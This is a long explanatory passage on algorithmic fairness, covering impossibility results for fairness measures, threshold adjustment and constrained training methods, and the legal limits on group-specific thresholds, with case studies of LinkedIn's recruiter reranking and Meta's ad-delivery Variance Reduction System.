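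A court could still choose which measure to equalise. Chouldechova calculated that with equal precision and equal false positive rates, the tool would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, up from 28%. In at least some cases, she prefers to let precision differ, for example by using separate thresholds. If the tool's error rates for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, the equation gives a precision of 70% for Black defendants, compared with 59% for white defendants.

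Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% have the outcome in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
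- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups, so in each group

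p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, or p × (1 − x + y) = y

Two different values of p can satisfy this only if y = 0 and x = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: if a score nearly meets all three conditions, either it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. The result also applies to risk estimates by human judges.

The theorem rules out meeting all the conditions at once, but one measure can still improve without making another worse. In the four-band example, selecting the top two bands gives a precision of 81% in A and 53% in B. If the employer found a test that made its error rates in B the same as in A, precision in B would rise to 65%. The gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate would disappear, and the gap in precision would shrink from 28 points to 16.

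Fairness limits that allow some tolerance can also be met together when exact equality on every measure is impossible. After the employer in the earlier example selected 20 more people from group B, the model met the four-fifths rule, and its error rates in the two groups were still within 3 points of each other. It would therefore also meet a 5-point limit on equalized odds, although precision would still differ between the groups by almost 20 points.

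### The case against equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argued that these conflicts matter less than they seem because equal error rates are a poor goal. In their view, a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone, based on the benefits and harms of the decision. For example, if the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, a court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%.

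Suppose a court does this with a score that gives everyone's exact risk. In one group, 20 of every 100 defendants have a 60% risk, and in another group 50 do. The rest have a 10% risk.

| Per 100 defendants | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 20 | 50 |
| Detained, would not reoffend | 8 | 20 |
| Released, would not reoffend | 72 | 45 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 31% |

The court treats people with the same risk identically and the score has no errors, yet one group's false positive rate is three times the other's. A group's error rates depend on both the threshold and how many people in the group are at high risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

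To bring the second group down to 10%, the court would have to release about 34 of its 50 high-risk defendants while detaining everyone with the same risk in the first group. About 20 of the 34 would reoffend. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, much of the harm would fall on the community the change was meant to protect. The court could instead detain low-risk people in the first group, but that would help nobody. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) showed that the best rules under several fairness definitions use race-specific thresholds, and that the loss of public safety in the Broward County data can be large.

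This argument is strong if the score measures risk. But COMPAS was trained to predict recorded reoffending, and ProPublica tested it against recorded reoffending too. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that biased arrest records can make a model overstate the risk of minority defendants. They also show that a calibrated score can discriminate. A bank that looks only at an applicant's neighbourhood may estimate default rates correctly for each area and still refuse creditworthy people in the poorer ones. A single threshold gives the bank little reason to gather the individual information that would identify these people, whereas under equal opportunity the bank loses money by not having it. The incentive argument of Hardt and colleagues is therefore most persuasive when an organisation could predict better but has not tried, which is also when the objection is weakest.

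### The legal problem

Group-specific thresholds treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, which laws against discrimination often directly prohibit. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model counts as such a test, an employer cannot lawfully fix a four-fifths failure by lowering B's threshold, and picking 20 extra people because they belong to B raises much the same problem. The employer can instead look for another model with less adverse impact and apply it to everyone.

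Government bodies in the US face a constitutional obstacle because courts presume that official decisions based on race are suspect. In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel could still cite university admissions as an area where a limited use of race was lawful, but in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. European law also limits preferences. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the European Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified candidates of the other sex.

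Using a protected attribute to make the score itself more accurate may be easier to defend. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a score that ignored sex overstated women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court accepted the use of sex in *State v. Loomis* (2016) because it improved accuracy. But the court did not rule on equal protection, because the defendant had not raised that claim.

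Building the bound into training can avoid asking for a person's group at the time of the decision.

### How threshold adjustment compares with later methods

Threshold adjustment has done well in tests despite its legal difficulties. André Cruz and Moritz Hardt, one of its inventors, compared it with later methods in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), using thousands of models on several tabular datasets. They argued that earlier comparisons were unfair because the methods started from models of different accuracy and allowed different gaps in error rates. They corrected for this with "unprocessing", which roughly reverses threshold adjustment to recover the accuracy a model could have had without the fairness constraint. Adjusting the thresholds of an accurate unconstrained model then matched or beat every other method they could evaluate, at every size of gap. An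 organisation that is allowed to use group membership in its decisions therefore has little reason to start with a more complicated method, at least for tabular data and limits on gaps in error rates.

Recent research has also clarified when a gap in error rates indicates a bad model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, studied how the best possible model behaves under different assumptions about why groups differ. If the inputs differ between groups but their relationship to the outcome is the same, the best model is calibrated in each group and its error rates generally differ. If only the base rates differ, and the distribution of inputs is the same across groups among qualified people and among unqualified people, a model that does not use group membership has equal error rates but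 is not calibrated within groups. The original hiring example is the second case, which is why it satisfied equalized odds without any adjustment.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions and reweighting the test data so that the groups have similar inputs. If the gap then disappears, the difference in inputs explains it. This can fail if the data do not represent the population, for example because inclusion depended on both the outcome and the group, and it is impossible to detect that problem from the data alone.

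Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, extended adjustment after training to models that predict an amount, such as a salary or an insurance price. Full statistical parity would require the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in every group, which can cost a lot of accuracy. Their method fixes the share of each group below a few chosen values, such as the cut-off a lender uses. It needs a second set of data with people's inputs and groups but not their outcomes, and the expected violation of the bound is at most

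C × (√(1/N) + K²/N)

where N is the number of people in that second set, K is the number of different values the model may predict and C is a constant that depends on the groups. With K fixed and N large, quadrupling the data roughly halves the limit, however good or bad the original model is. But the guarantee covers only the chosen values, so a lender that later moves its cut-off loses it, and the method needs each new person's group, just as the 2016 version does.

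## 2017 to 2019: writing the bound into training

Like reweighting, training with a bound requires people's groups only in the training data. The developer sets the learning algorithm a constrained problem:

minimise error(h) subject to |gap(h)| ≤ ε

Here h is a model, and error(h) is the share of people for whom its decision differs from the recorded outcome. The gap is the difference between groups in the chosen measure, and ε is the tolerance, the largest gap allowed.

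A developer could instead add the gap to the error as a penalty and adjust the penalty's weight by hand. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that this is harder to manage because the weights for different goals can affect each other in unexpected ways. A bound of 5 points means the same thing however many other bounds the model must meet. Most of the methods below still use penalties, but an algorithm sets their weights.

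### Replacing the selection rate with a covariance

Developers fit many models by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the model's numbers a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This requires a quantity that changes smoothly, but a selection rate changes in jumps. If the threshold is 0.50 and an applicant's score rises from 0.41 to 0.43, the decision is still no and the rate stays the same. The rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the algorithm can't use it to decide how to adjust the model. A limit on selection rates also makes the problem non-convex, which means the algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is not the best one.

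Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, replaced the selection rate with a smoother quantity. Their method uses each person's signed distance d from the decision boundary, which is positive for people the model selects and negative for those it rejects. It then limits the covariance between this distance and group membership:

|(1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × d(xᵢ)| ≤ c

N is the number of people, zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to the protected group and 0 otherwise, z̄ is the average of these values, and xᵢ is the person's other inputs. The covariance is the difference between the two groups' average distances, multiplied by each group's share of the people. For linear models such as logistic regression, the training problem remains convex and is about as easy to solve as before.

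Equal average distances do not guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose each group has five people. In group A, four have a distance of +1 and one has −4. In group B, one has +4 and four have −1. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, but the model selects 80% of A and 20% of B. Zafar and colleagues acknowledged that they had observed the link between covariance and selection rates only in experiments and could not derive it.

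The link held in their tests on two public datasets. In Adult, the task is to predict from census records who earns more than $50,000 a year. In Bank, it is to predict which of a bank's customers will take out a term deposit. Lowering c brought the selection rates closer together, often with little loss of accuracy. On Bank, though, the model closed the gap between age groups by levelling down, meaning only by rejecting people it would otherwise have selected.

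A second version of the method instead minimizes the covariance while limiting the loss of accuracy. It can also prevent the model from rejecting specified people whom the unconstrained model selected. This avoids levelling down but loses more accuracy for the same ratio of selection rates.

### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) limits a classifier's decisions directly. It turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems with weighted examples, so the method works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights. The method can handle statistical parity, equalized odds and several other measures, but not equal precision.

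The first step is to give the bound a price. If the model selects group A more often than group B, the method combines the error and the excess gap in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(h, λ) = error(h) + λ × (gap(h) − ε)

The number λ is the penalty on the gap. One routine, the learner, chooses a model that makes L small, while another, the auditor, chooses a penalty that makes L large. The auditor therefore raises the penalty when the gap exceeds the tolerance and lowers it when the gap is smaller.

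1. The auditor starts with the same penalty on every bound.
2. The learner turns the penalties into weights on the training examples and fits a model.
3. The auditor measures the model's gaps and raises the penalty on each bound that the model violates, with a larger increase for a larger violation. The total penalty has a cap.
4. The two routines repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither could improve its result by more than a small set amount.
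5. The final decision rule is a random mixture of all the fitted models. For each new person, it draws one model and uses that model's decision.

The weights in step 2 follow from the Lagrangian. Take the 2,000 applicants from the hiring example, half of them in each group. One mistake adds 1/2,000 to the error. Selecting one more person from A adds 1/1,000 to the gap, which costs as much as 2λ mistakes. Selecting one more person from B saves the same amount. With a penalty of 0.1, the costs in units of one mistake are:

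| | Cost of selecting | Cost of rejecting | Better decision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 0.2 | 1 | Select | 0.8 |
| A, unqualified | 1.2 | 0 | Reject | 1.2 |
| B, qualified | −0.2 | 1 | Select | 1.2 |
| B, unqualified | 0.8 | 0 | Reject | 0.8 |

Each applicant's weight is the difference between the cost of selecting them and the cost of rejecting them. These weights are close to those from Kamiran and Calders's reweighting for the same applicants, but reweighting calculates its weights once from the data, while the auditor keeps changing them in response to the model's decisions. If the penalty rose above 0.5, selecting a qualified member of A would cost more than rejecting them, so the method would in effect relabel that person as unqualified, much as massaging does.

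The final mixture is necessary because there may be no good single model exactly at the bound. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the learner has two good candidates. The first has a gap of 0.20 and an error of 0.15, and the second has no gap and an error of 0.19. Their Lagrangians are

first model: 0.15 + λ × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.15 + 0.15λ

second model: 0.19 + λ × (0 − 0.05) = 0.19 − 0.05λ

The learner's objective has the same value for both models when the penalty, λ, is 0.2. Below 0.2, the learner selects the first model, which violates the bound, so the auditor raises the penalty. Above 0.2, the learner selects the second model, and the auditor lowers the penalty. The penalty settles near 0.2 while the learner alternates between the models, using the first 25% of the time and the second 75%.

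| | Share of decisions | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 25% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Second model | 75% | 0 | 0.19 |
| Mixture | 100% | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The mixture's gap and error are both weighted averages. An organisation that insisted on one model would have to use the second and accept an error of 0.19. The penalty is also the rate at which tightening the bound raises error, here 0.2 points for each point taken off the gap.

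A random mixture can give two identical applicants different answers, which an employer or court might find hard to defend. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also offer a method that tries many penalty values and keeps the best single model. This is practical for two groups, but with four groups the search has three dimensions for statistical parity and six for equalized odds, which they consider too computationally demanding.

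The tolerance limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, one group can therefore be 5 points above the overall rate and another 5 points below. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, warns that in AIF360's version the difference between two groups can be up to twice the number the user enters.

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues tested the reductions method on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, records of US law students and a Dutch census. Reweighting often left a substantial gap between groups. Threshold adjustment removed the gap but sometimes made more errors than the reductions method at a similar gap. Cruz and Hardt later found threshold adjustment at least as good. Agarwal and colleagues also gave every method the person's group as an input, so their tests do not show how much accuracy an organisation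 loses by leaving it out.

The original method handles only yes-or-no decisions, and developers usually apply it with one fairness measure at a time. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to decisions with more than two possible outcomes.

### Bounds for models trained by gradient descent

The reductions method assumes that the learner can solve each weighted problem, which is a strong assumption for a neural network. Developers train these networks by gradient descent, so the zero gradient of the selection rate becomes a problem again. They usually replace each yes-or-no decision with a smooth stand-in. Under one stand-in, the hinge, a person whose score is 2 above the cut-off counts as three selections, and a person 0.5 below it counts as half a selection. A model can satisfy a bound on these numbers and still violate the bound on actual decisions,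 or it can lose accuracy by meeting a stricter limit than required.

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, noticed that only the learner needs a gradient. The auditor needs only the amount by which the model violates each bound, which can be calculated by counting decisions. In their method, the learner therefore trains on the smooth stand-in while the auditor sets the penalties from the real counts. The two routines no longer optimise the same quantity, so the usual theory of such games does not apply and the method needs a different rule for updating the penalties. The method also ends in a random mixture of models, but linear programming can reduce this to at most one more model than there are bounds.

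They tried this on Adult with four bounds, one each for women, men, Black people and white people. Each group's true positive rate had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. On test data, the results for the two groups that started below the limit were:

| Training | Error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bounds | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Stand-in for both routines | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
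| Stand-in for the learner, real counts for the auditor | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

With the stand-in alone, the model overshot the bounds and made more errors. With real counts, it met all four bounds on the training data with almost no increase in errors, but narrowly missed two of them on the test data. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) addresses such misses by having the auditor count decisions on data the learner has not trained on.

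The guarantee may not hold for neural networks. It assumes either that the learner's problem is convex or that the learner can find a nearly optimal model at every step, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find one.

### Combinations of groups

A model can satisfy a bound on race and a bound on sex and still treat a combination of the two very differently. Suppose 400 people apply, with 100 in each combination of race and sex:

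| Selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 40% |
| White applicants | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40% |
| All applicants | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A classifier can satisfy statistical parity exactly for race and for sex, yet select 20% of Black men and white women and 60% of Black women and white men. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party.

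An organisation could add a bound for each of these four combinations, but the number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 59,048 subgroups that fix at least one attribute and ignore the rest. Many of them contain few people, so some will show large gaps by chance.

Kearns and colleagues treat the audit as a prediction problem, which avoids checking the subgroups one by one. The auditor tries to predict the model's decisions from protected attributes alone. In the example, always guessing "rejected" is right for 240 of the 400 applicants, or 60%. Guessing "selected" for white men and Black women and "rejected" for everyone else is right for 280, or 70%. The higher accuracy shows that the model treats these subgroups differently, and the subgroups can be read from the second rule.

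*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises the proof that finding a subgroup for which a model violates the fairness bound is as hard as a learning problem with no efficient solution in the worst case. Standard learning algorithms often manage it in practice, but an audit that finds no violation is only evidence of fairness, not proof. The training method uses a learner and an auditor, as in the reductions method, except that the auditor searches for the worst subgroup in each round. The result is again a random mixture of models.

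The problem also occurs outside invented examples. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Kearns and colleagues found in 2019 that common methods, including reweighting and adjustment after training, often met their bounds on single attributes but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes. An organisation that tests race and sex only separately could easily miss these gaps.

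### What a bound costs in accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much a bound reduces accuracy, partly because they have tested very different problems. Rodolfa and colleagues reported in 2021 that the loss was small in public-policy problems. Agarwal and colleagues found that almost all the methods they tested could reduce the gap substantially with little effect on accuracy, with the Dutch census as the main exception. But Hardt and colleagues and Corbett-Davies and colleagues had earlier estimated large losses in profit and public safety.

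Cotter and colleagues found both small and large losses in accuracy in one study. They used public datasets and tasks from Google, where some bounds applied to countries or regions instead of protected attributes. The table compares ordinary training with one version of their two-player method. "Excess" is how far the worst-off group was beyond its bound on test data, in percentage points.

| Task and bound | Error without bound | Error with bound | Excess without bound | Excess with bound |
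|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: selection rates by age | 9.4% | 9.5% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Adult: true positive rates by race and sex | 14.3% | 14.3% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| COMPAS: true positive rates by race and sex | 31.1% | 31.7% | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| Matching business listings: mainly true positive rates by country | 15.2% | 19.8% | 23.6 | 9.0 |
| Filtering search results: previously correct decisions kept, by region | 27.6% | 32.4% | 32.3 | 1.3 |

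The two large increases in error occurred where the unconstrained model was furthest from the bound. On Adult, the bound barely increased error but did not narrow the gap on new data, so accuracy should be reported alongside the gap. Another version of the method reduced the excess on Adult to 0.6 points at the same error of 14.3%.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the model's inputs. In the earlier example, a professional certificate is the only useful input. Selecting everyone who holds one gives an error of 20% and a gap of 12 points between A and B. If the employer may not use group membership in its decisions, the most accurate way to reduce the gap to 5 points is to select a random 42% of certificate holders and nobody else. The error rises to 32%. The selection rates fall to 21% and 16%, which is levelling down, and their ratio is still 0.76, so the employer still fails the four-fifths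 rule.

An employer that could use the group could reach the same 5-point gap with much less error by rejecting 70 of the 500 certificate holders in A at random, which raises the error only to 22%. Real datasets have more inputs and therefore more alternatives, so the difference is usually less extreme. Still, when few inputs are available, getting the legal advantage of training with a bound can mean losing a lot of accuracy.

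All these figures measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, so a model that stops copying biased decisions can look less accurate, as a fairer program would have at St George's. Zafar and colleagues consider limits on selection rates most suitable when the records may be biased, and recommend other measures when the records reliably show which past decisions were right.

### Exact equality and certified individual fairness

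Later research has tried to make the bounds stricter. In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, Barthakur and Chamon (2025) removed the tolerance and required equal selection rates. An ordinary bound needs two penalties for each group, one for rates that are too high and one for rates that are too low, while exact equality needs only one, which can be positive or negative. They show that the method can approximate the best solution if the model is flexible enough and the dataset large enough, but their theory requires stronger assumptions than the theory for bounds with a tolerance.

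Tests of the method on COMPAS used ten random splits into training and test data. Requiring exact equality left about the same gap as a tolerance of 0.0001, while a tolerance of 0.01 left a noticeably larger one. The main benefit is that developers don't have to search for a suitable tolerance. The method can also set a specific selection rate for every group. A rate of 50% gave the same test accuracy as ordinary parity, but rates of 10% and 90% produced models that gave nearly everyone the same answer. Training still applied the exact requirement to a smooth approximation of the decisions, so a gap could remain in the decisions themselves.

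In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) sought to guarantee fairness for individuals. They call a model individually fair if changing only a person's protected attribute never changes the decision, for every possible combination of inputs and not just for the people in a dataset. This definition is narrower than the one Dwork and colleagues proposed, because it compares each person only with copies of themselves that differ in the protected attribute.

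It is difficult to prove that a finished network is fair. An earlier verification program examined 25 trained classifiers, found violations in 19 and reached no conclusion on the other six. Zhang and Sun start with a network whose parameters are random and close to zero. The same program proved such networks fair in 2 to 38 minutes. During training, they randomly replace some people's protected attribute with a different value, at a rate chosen so that the updates should not make the network depend on the attribute. Their proof applies to the average update, and the risk of straying from that average shrinks as the number of samples grows.

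They tested the method on six datasets, and no decision on the test data changed when they altered the attribute. Ordinary training did much worse on some of them:

| Dataset and attribute | Decisions unchanged, ordinary training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 96.4% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Bank, age | 84.2% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| COMPAS, race | 90.1% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
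| Law school, sex | 25.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

On the Adult dataset, the method added only about 2% to the training time. It reduced accuracy only slightly on every dataset except COMPAS, where accuracy fell by almost 5 points.

However, a model that never receives the protected attribute passes the same test automatically, and Zhang and Sun do not compare their networks with such a model. The test also does not detect bias that arises through proxies. The postcode model from the earlier example would count as individually fair, because changing an applicant's group would not alter its decisions, yet it falls far short of the four-fifths rule.

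## From 2018: representative search results and advertising audiences

A recruiter who searches for accountants on a jobs site may get thousands of names in ranked order and read only the first page. People far down the list then have little chance of being contacted, even though the ranking model rejects nobody. Similarly, an online platform shows each advert to only some of the people who could have seen it. In both cases, limits on the algorithm usually specify how representative the search results or the advert's audience must be.

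### LinkedIn's recruiter search

In 2018 LinkedIn began to reorder the results in Recruiter, its search tool for employers, to make them representative by sex. LinkedIn researchers Sahin Cem Geyik, Stuart Ambler and Krishnaram Kenthapadi described the method in 2019. It leaves the ranking model unchanged and rearranges the candidates in a separate step after the model has scored them, so it is related to threshold adjustment.

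The reference population is everyone who matches the search. If 40% of the matching candidates are women, the target share p for women is 0.4. The bound applies at every position in the list, because a limit on the whole list would allow all the women to be at the bottom. Among the first k candidates, each group must have

at least p × k members, rounded down, and at most p × k members, rounded up

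The algorithm fills the list from the top:

1. It checks whether any group would fall below its minimum at this position. If so, it places the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that are short.
2. Otherwise, it places the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.
3. It moves to the next position and repeats the check.

Suppose the best men score 95, 93, 90 and 86, and the best women score 88, 84 and 79. Ranked by score alone, the top five would be four men and one woman. With a target of 40% women, the algorithm produces a different list:

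| Position | Minimum number of women | Women already placed | Candidate placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Man, 95 | Highest score |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Man, 93 | Highest score |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Woman, 88 | Minimum for women |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Man, 90 | Highest score |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Woman, 84 | Minimum for women |

The top five now has three men and two women, and each woman who moved up passed a man who scored only two points higher.

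LinkedIn tested the method on live searches by giving some recruiters the reordered results and others the original ones. The share of searches with representative results nearly tripled, to about 95%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn introduced the method for all Recruiter users worldwide. The test did not measure whether employers hired more women.

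The bound also allows one group to rank consistently a little lower than the other. Because the minimum is rounded down, a list with a 40% target for women can place them only at positions 3, 5, 8 and 10 of the first ten. The simple algorithm is guaranteed to meet every minimum only when there are three groups or fewer. With four or more, several groups can need the same position at once, and Geyik and colleagues offer a second algorithm for those cases.

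A larger limitation is that the target depends on the search. If an employer searches for a job title that women use less often than men with the same experience, fewer women match and the target for women falls. The method corrects the ranking of matching candidates but not the employer's choice of search terms.

### How a neutral advert reaches a skewed audience

LinkedIn can rearrange its own list, but an advertiser has much less control over who sees an advert. The advertiser chooses an audience, a budget, a picture and some text. Each time there is space to show a user an advert, the platform holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses to pick the winner:

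total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a learned model's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Meta usually also sets the bid for the advertiser, within their budget.

An advert aimed equally at men and women can become skewed in two ways. Suppose its bid is 4 and its quality score is 0.01:

| | Men | Women |
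|---|---|---|
| **Different predicted clicks** | | |
| Estimated action rate | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Total value | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| Best competing advert | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Result | Wins | Loses |
| **Different competition** | | |
| Estimated action rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Total value | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Best competing advert | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Result | Wins | Loses |

In the first case, the model predicts that women will be less interested than men. In the second, it predicts equal interest, but other advertisers pay more to reach women. In practice, predictions and competing bids vary from user to user, so the audience usually skews toward men but still includes some women.

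Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found evidence of the second mechanism in a 2019 study. They ran a Facebook advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and aimed it at both men and women. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Predicted interest was an unlikely explanation, because the women who saw the advert were more likely to click on it than the men. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that showing adverts to young women costs more because many advertisers want to reach them. On this explanation, a system that selects the cheapest views will show the advert to men instead, even if no advertiser in the auction has any view about women in science.

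Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues studied the first mechanism in the same year by buying several adverts at once, with the same target audience and budget, and changing only the content. Any difference in who saw the adverts then had to come from the platform's response to the content. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi jobs reached one that was about 75% Black.

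Users' reactions could have caused these differences, if men had clicked on the lumber adverts and the system had then shown them to more men. To test this, Ali and colleagues made the pictures almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Delivery was skewed in much the same way as with visible pictures, so the platform was predicting from the image itself who would be interested.

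Advertisers can do little about either mechanism. They can't see the predictions or the competing bids, and Meta doesn't report the race of the people who saw an advert. Meta also stops advertisers from targeting US housing, employment and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). This prevents deliberate exclusion, but an employer who notices too few women in the audience also can't buy more views among women.

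Removing protected attributes from Meta's tools did not solve the problem either. Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, Meta changed a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. Imana and colleagues cite a 2022 audit that found the changed tool's audiences were still demographically biased. As with deleting the group column from a hiring dataset, other data can act as proxies for the removed attributes, and a platform with detailed records of people's behaviour has many such proxies.

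### The 2022 settlement and the variance formula

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act over adverts for homes, mortgages and related services. According to the Justice Department, this was its first case under the Act to challenge algorithmic bias. The government objected to Meta's options for choosing an audience, its tool for finding similar users, and the delivery algorithms that picked which members of the chosen audience would see an advert. It alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Meta denied liability but settled the same day. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, stopped offering the similar-users tool for housing adverts, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

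The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people among them who saw the advert in question. For each group, the system calculates two shares of impressions, where an impression is one showing of an advert to one user:

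- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the impressions, from every advertiser, that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days.
- The delivery ratio is the group's share of this advert's impressions.

The variance is half the sum of the differences between them, ignoring plus and minus signs:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

This is unrelated to the variance in statistics textbooks. It is the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another to make the two distributions match. Meta calculates it separately for sex and for race, with four racial categories. For example:

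| | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| White | 55% | 63% | 8 points |
| Other | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 20 points, so the variance is 10%. The settlement's looser limit is 10%, so this advert just passes, even though Black users received only a third of the impressions that their eligible ratio implies. A limit on differences can allow a large proportional shortfall when the group is small. This advert would have failed a limit on ratios, such as the four-fifths rule.

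The reference population is also unusual because it weights people by how many adverts they see. If an eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women, but each woman sees 300 adverts a month and each man sees 200, the eligible ratio for women is 60%. An advert with impressions split equally between men and women would then have a variance of 10%.

### Adjusting the bids

Once enough people have seen an advert, the system measures the variance, applies a multiplier to the bids to bring the delivery ratios closer to the eligible ratios, and repeats this throughout the campaign. In the example where other advertisers pay more to reach women, the advert's total value is 0.050 and its best competitor's is 0.055. Any multiplier above 1.125 wins the auction, because 1.125 raises the advert's total value to match the competitor's (4 × 1.125 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.055). The system can also lower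 bids for users in a group that has received too many impressions.

A learned model decides whether to raise or lower the bid for each user. It receives the latest variance measurement and an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises what Meta knows about the user), but not the user's sex or race. The embedding must carry some information about sex and race, or the model could not tell which bids to raise. In effect, the system relies on proxies for these traits, which also helped to create the skew it is correcting. The advertiser doesn't see the multiplier or its effect on the price.

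### Estimating race from surname and location

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but keeps no record of their race. To measure racial variance, it uses a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and places:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / S

S is the sum of the same product over all racial groups, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people with a user's surname are white and 40% are Black. The user lives in an area with 1 in 100,000 of the country's white people and 4 in 100,000 of its Black people. The products are in the ratio 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6, so the user has a 27% probability of being white and a 73% probability of being Black. The formula assumes that, within each racial group, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

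Meta assigns a user to a group if the probability is at least 50%, so it would count this user as Black. Many such assignments are wrong, and random errors make an audience look more balanced than it is. Suppose two groups are the same size and one assignment in five is wrong in each. If 60% of an advert's impressions go to the first group, the measured share will be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%, so the measured variance will be 6% when the true variance is 10%. With these error rates, an advert with a true variance of 16% would still pass the 10% limit. Imana and colleagues also warn that ignoring errors in estimated race can cause disparities to be underestimated.

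Meta adds random noise to the racial counts to protect privacy. It leaves out impressions when it can't estimate a user's race, for instance when it doesn't know where the user lives or when fewer than 100 adults live in the area. Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance, examined these choices in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). It found that the results were sensitive to the 50% cut-off, but accepted the cut-off because researchers, companies and regulators commonly use it.

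### The coverage targets and the compliance reports

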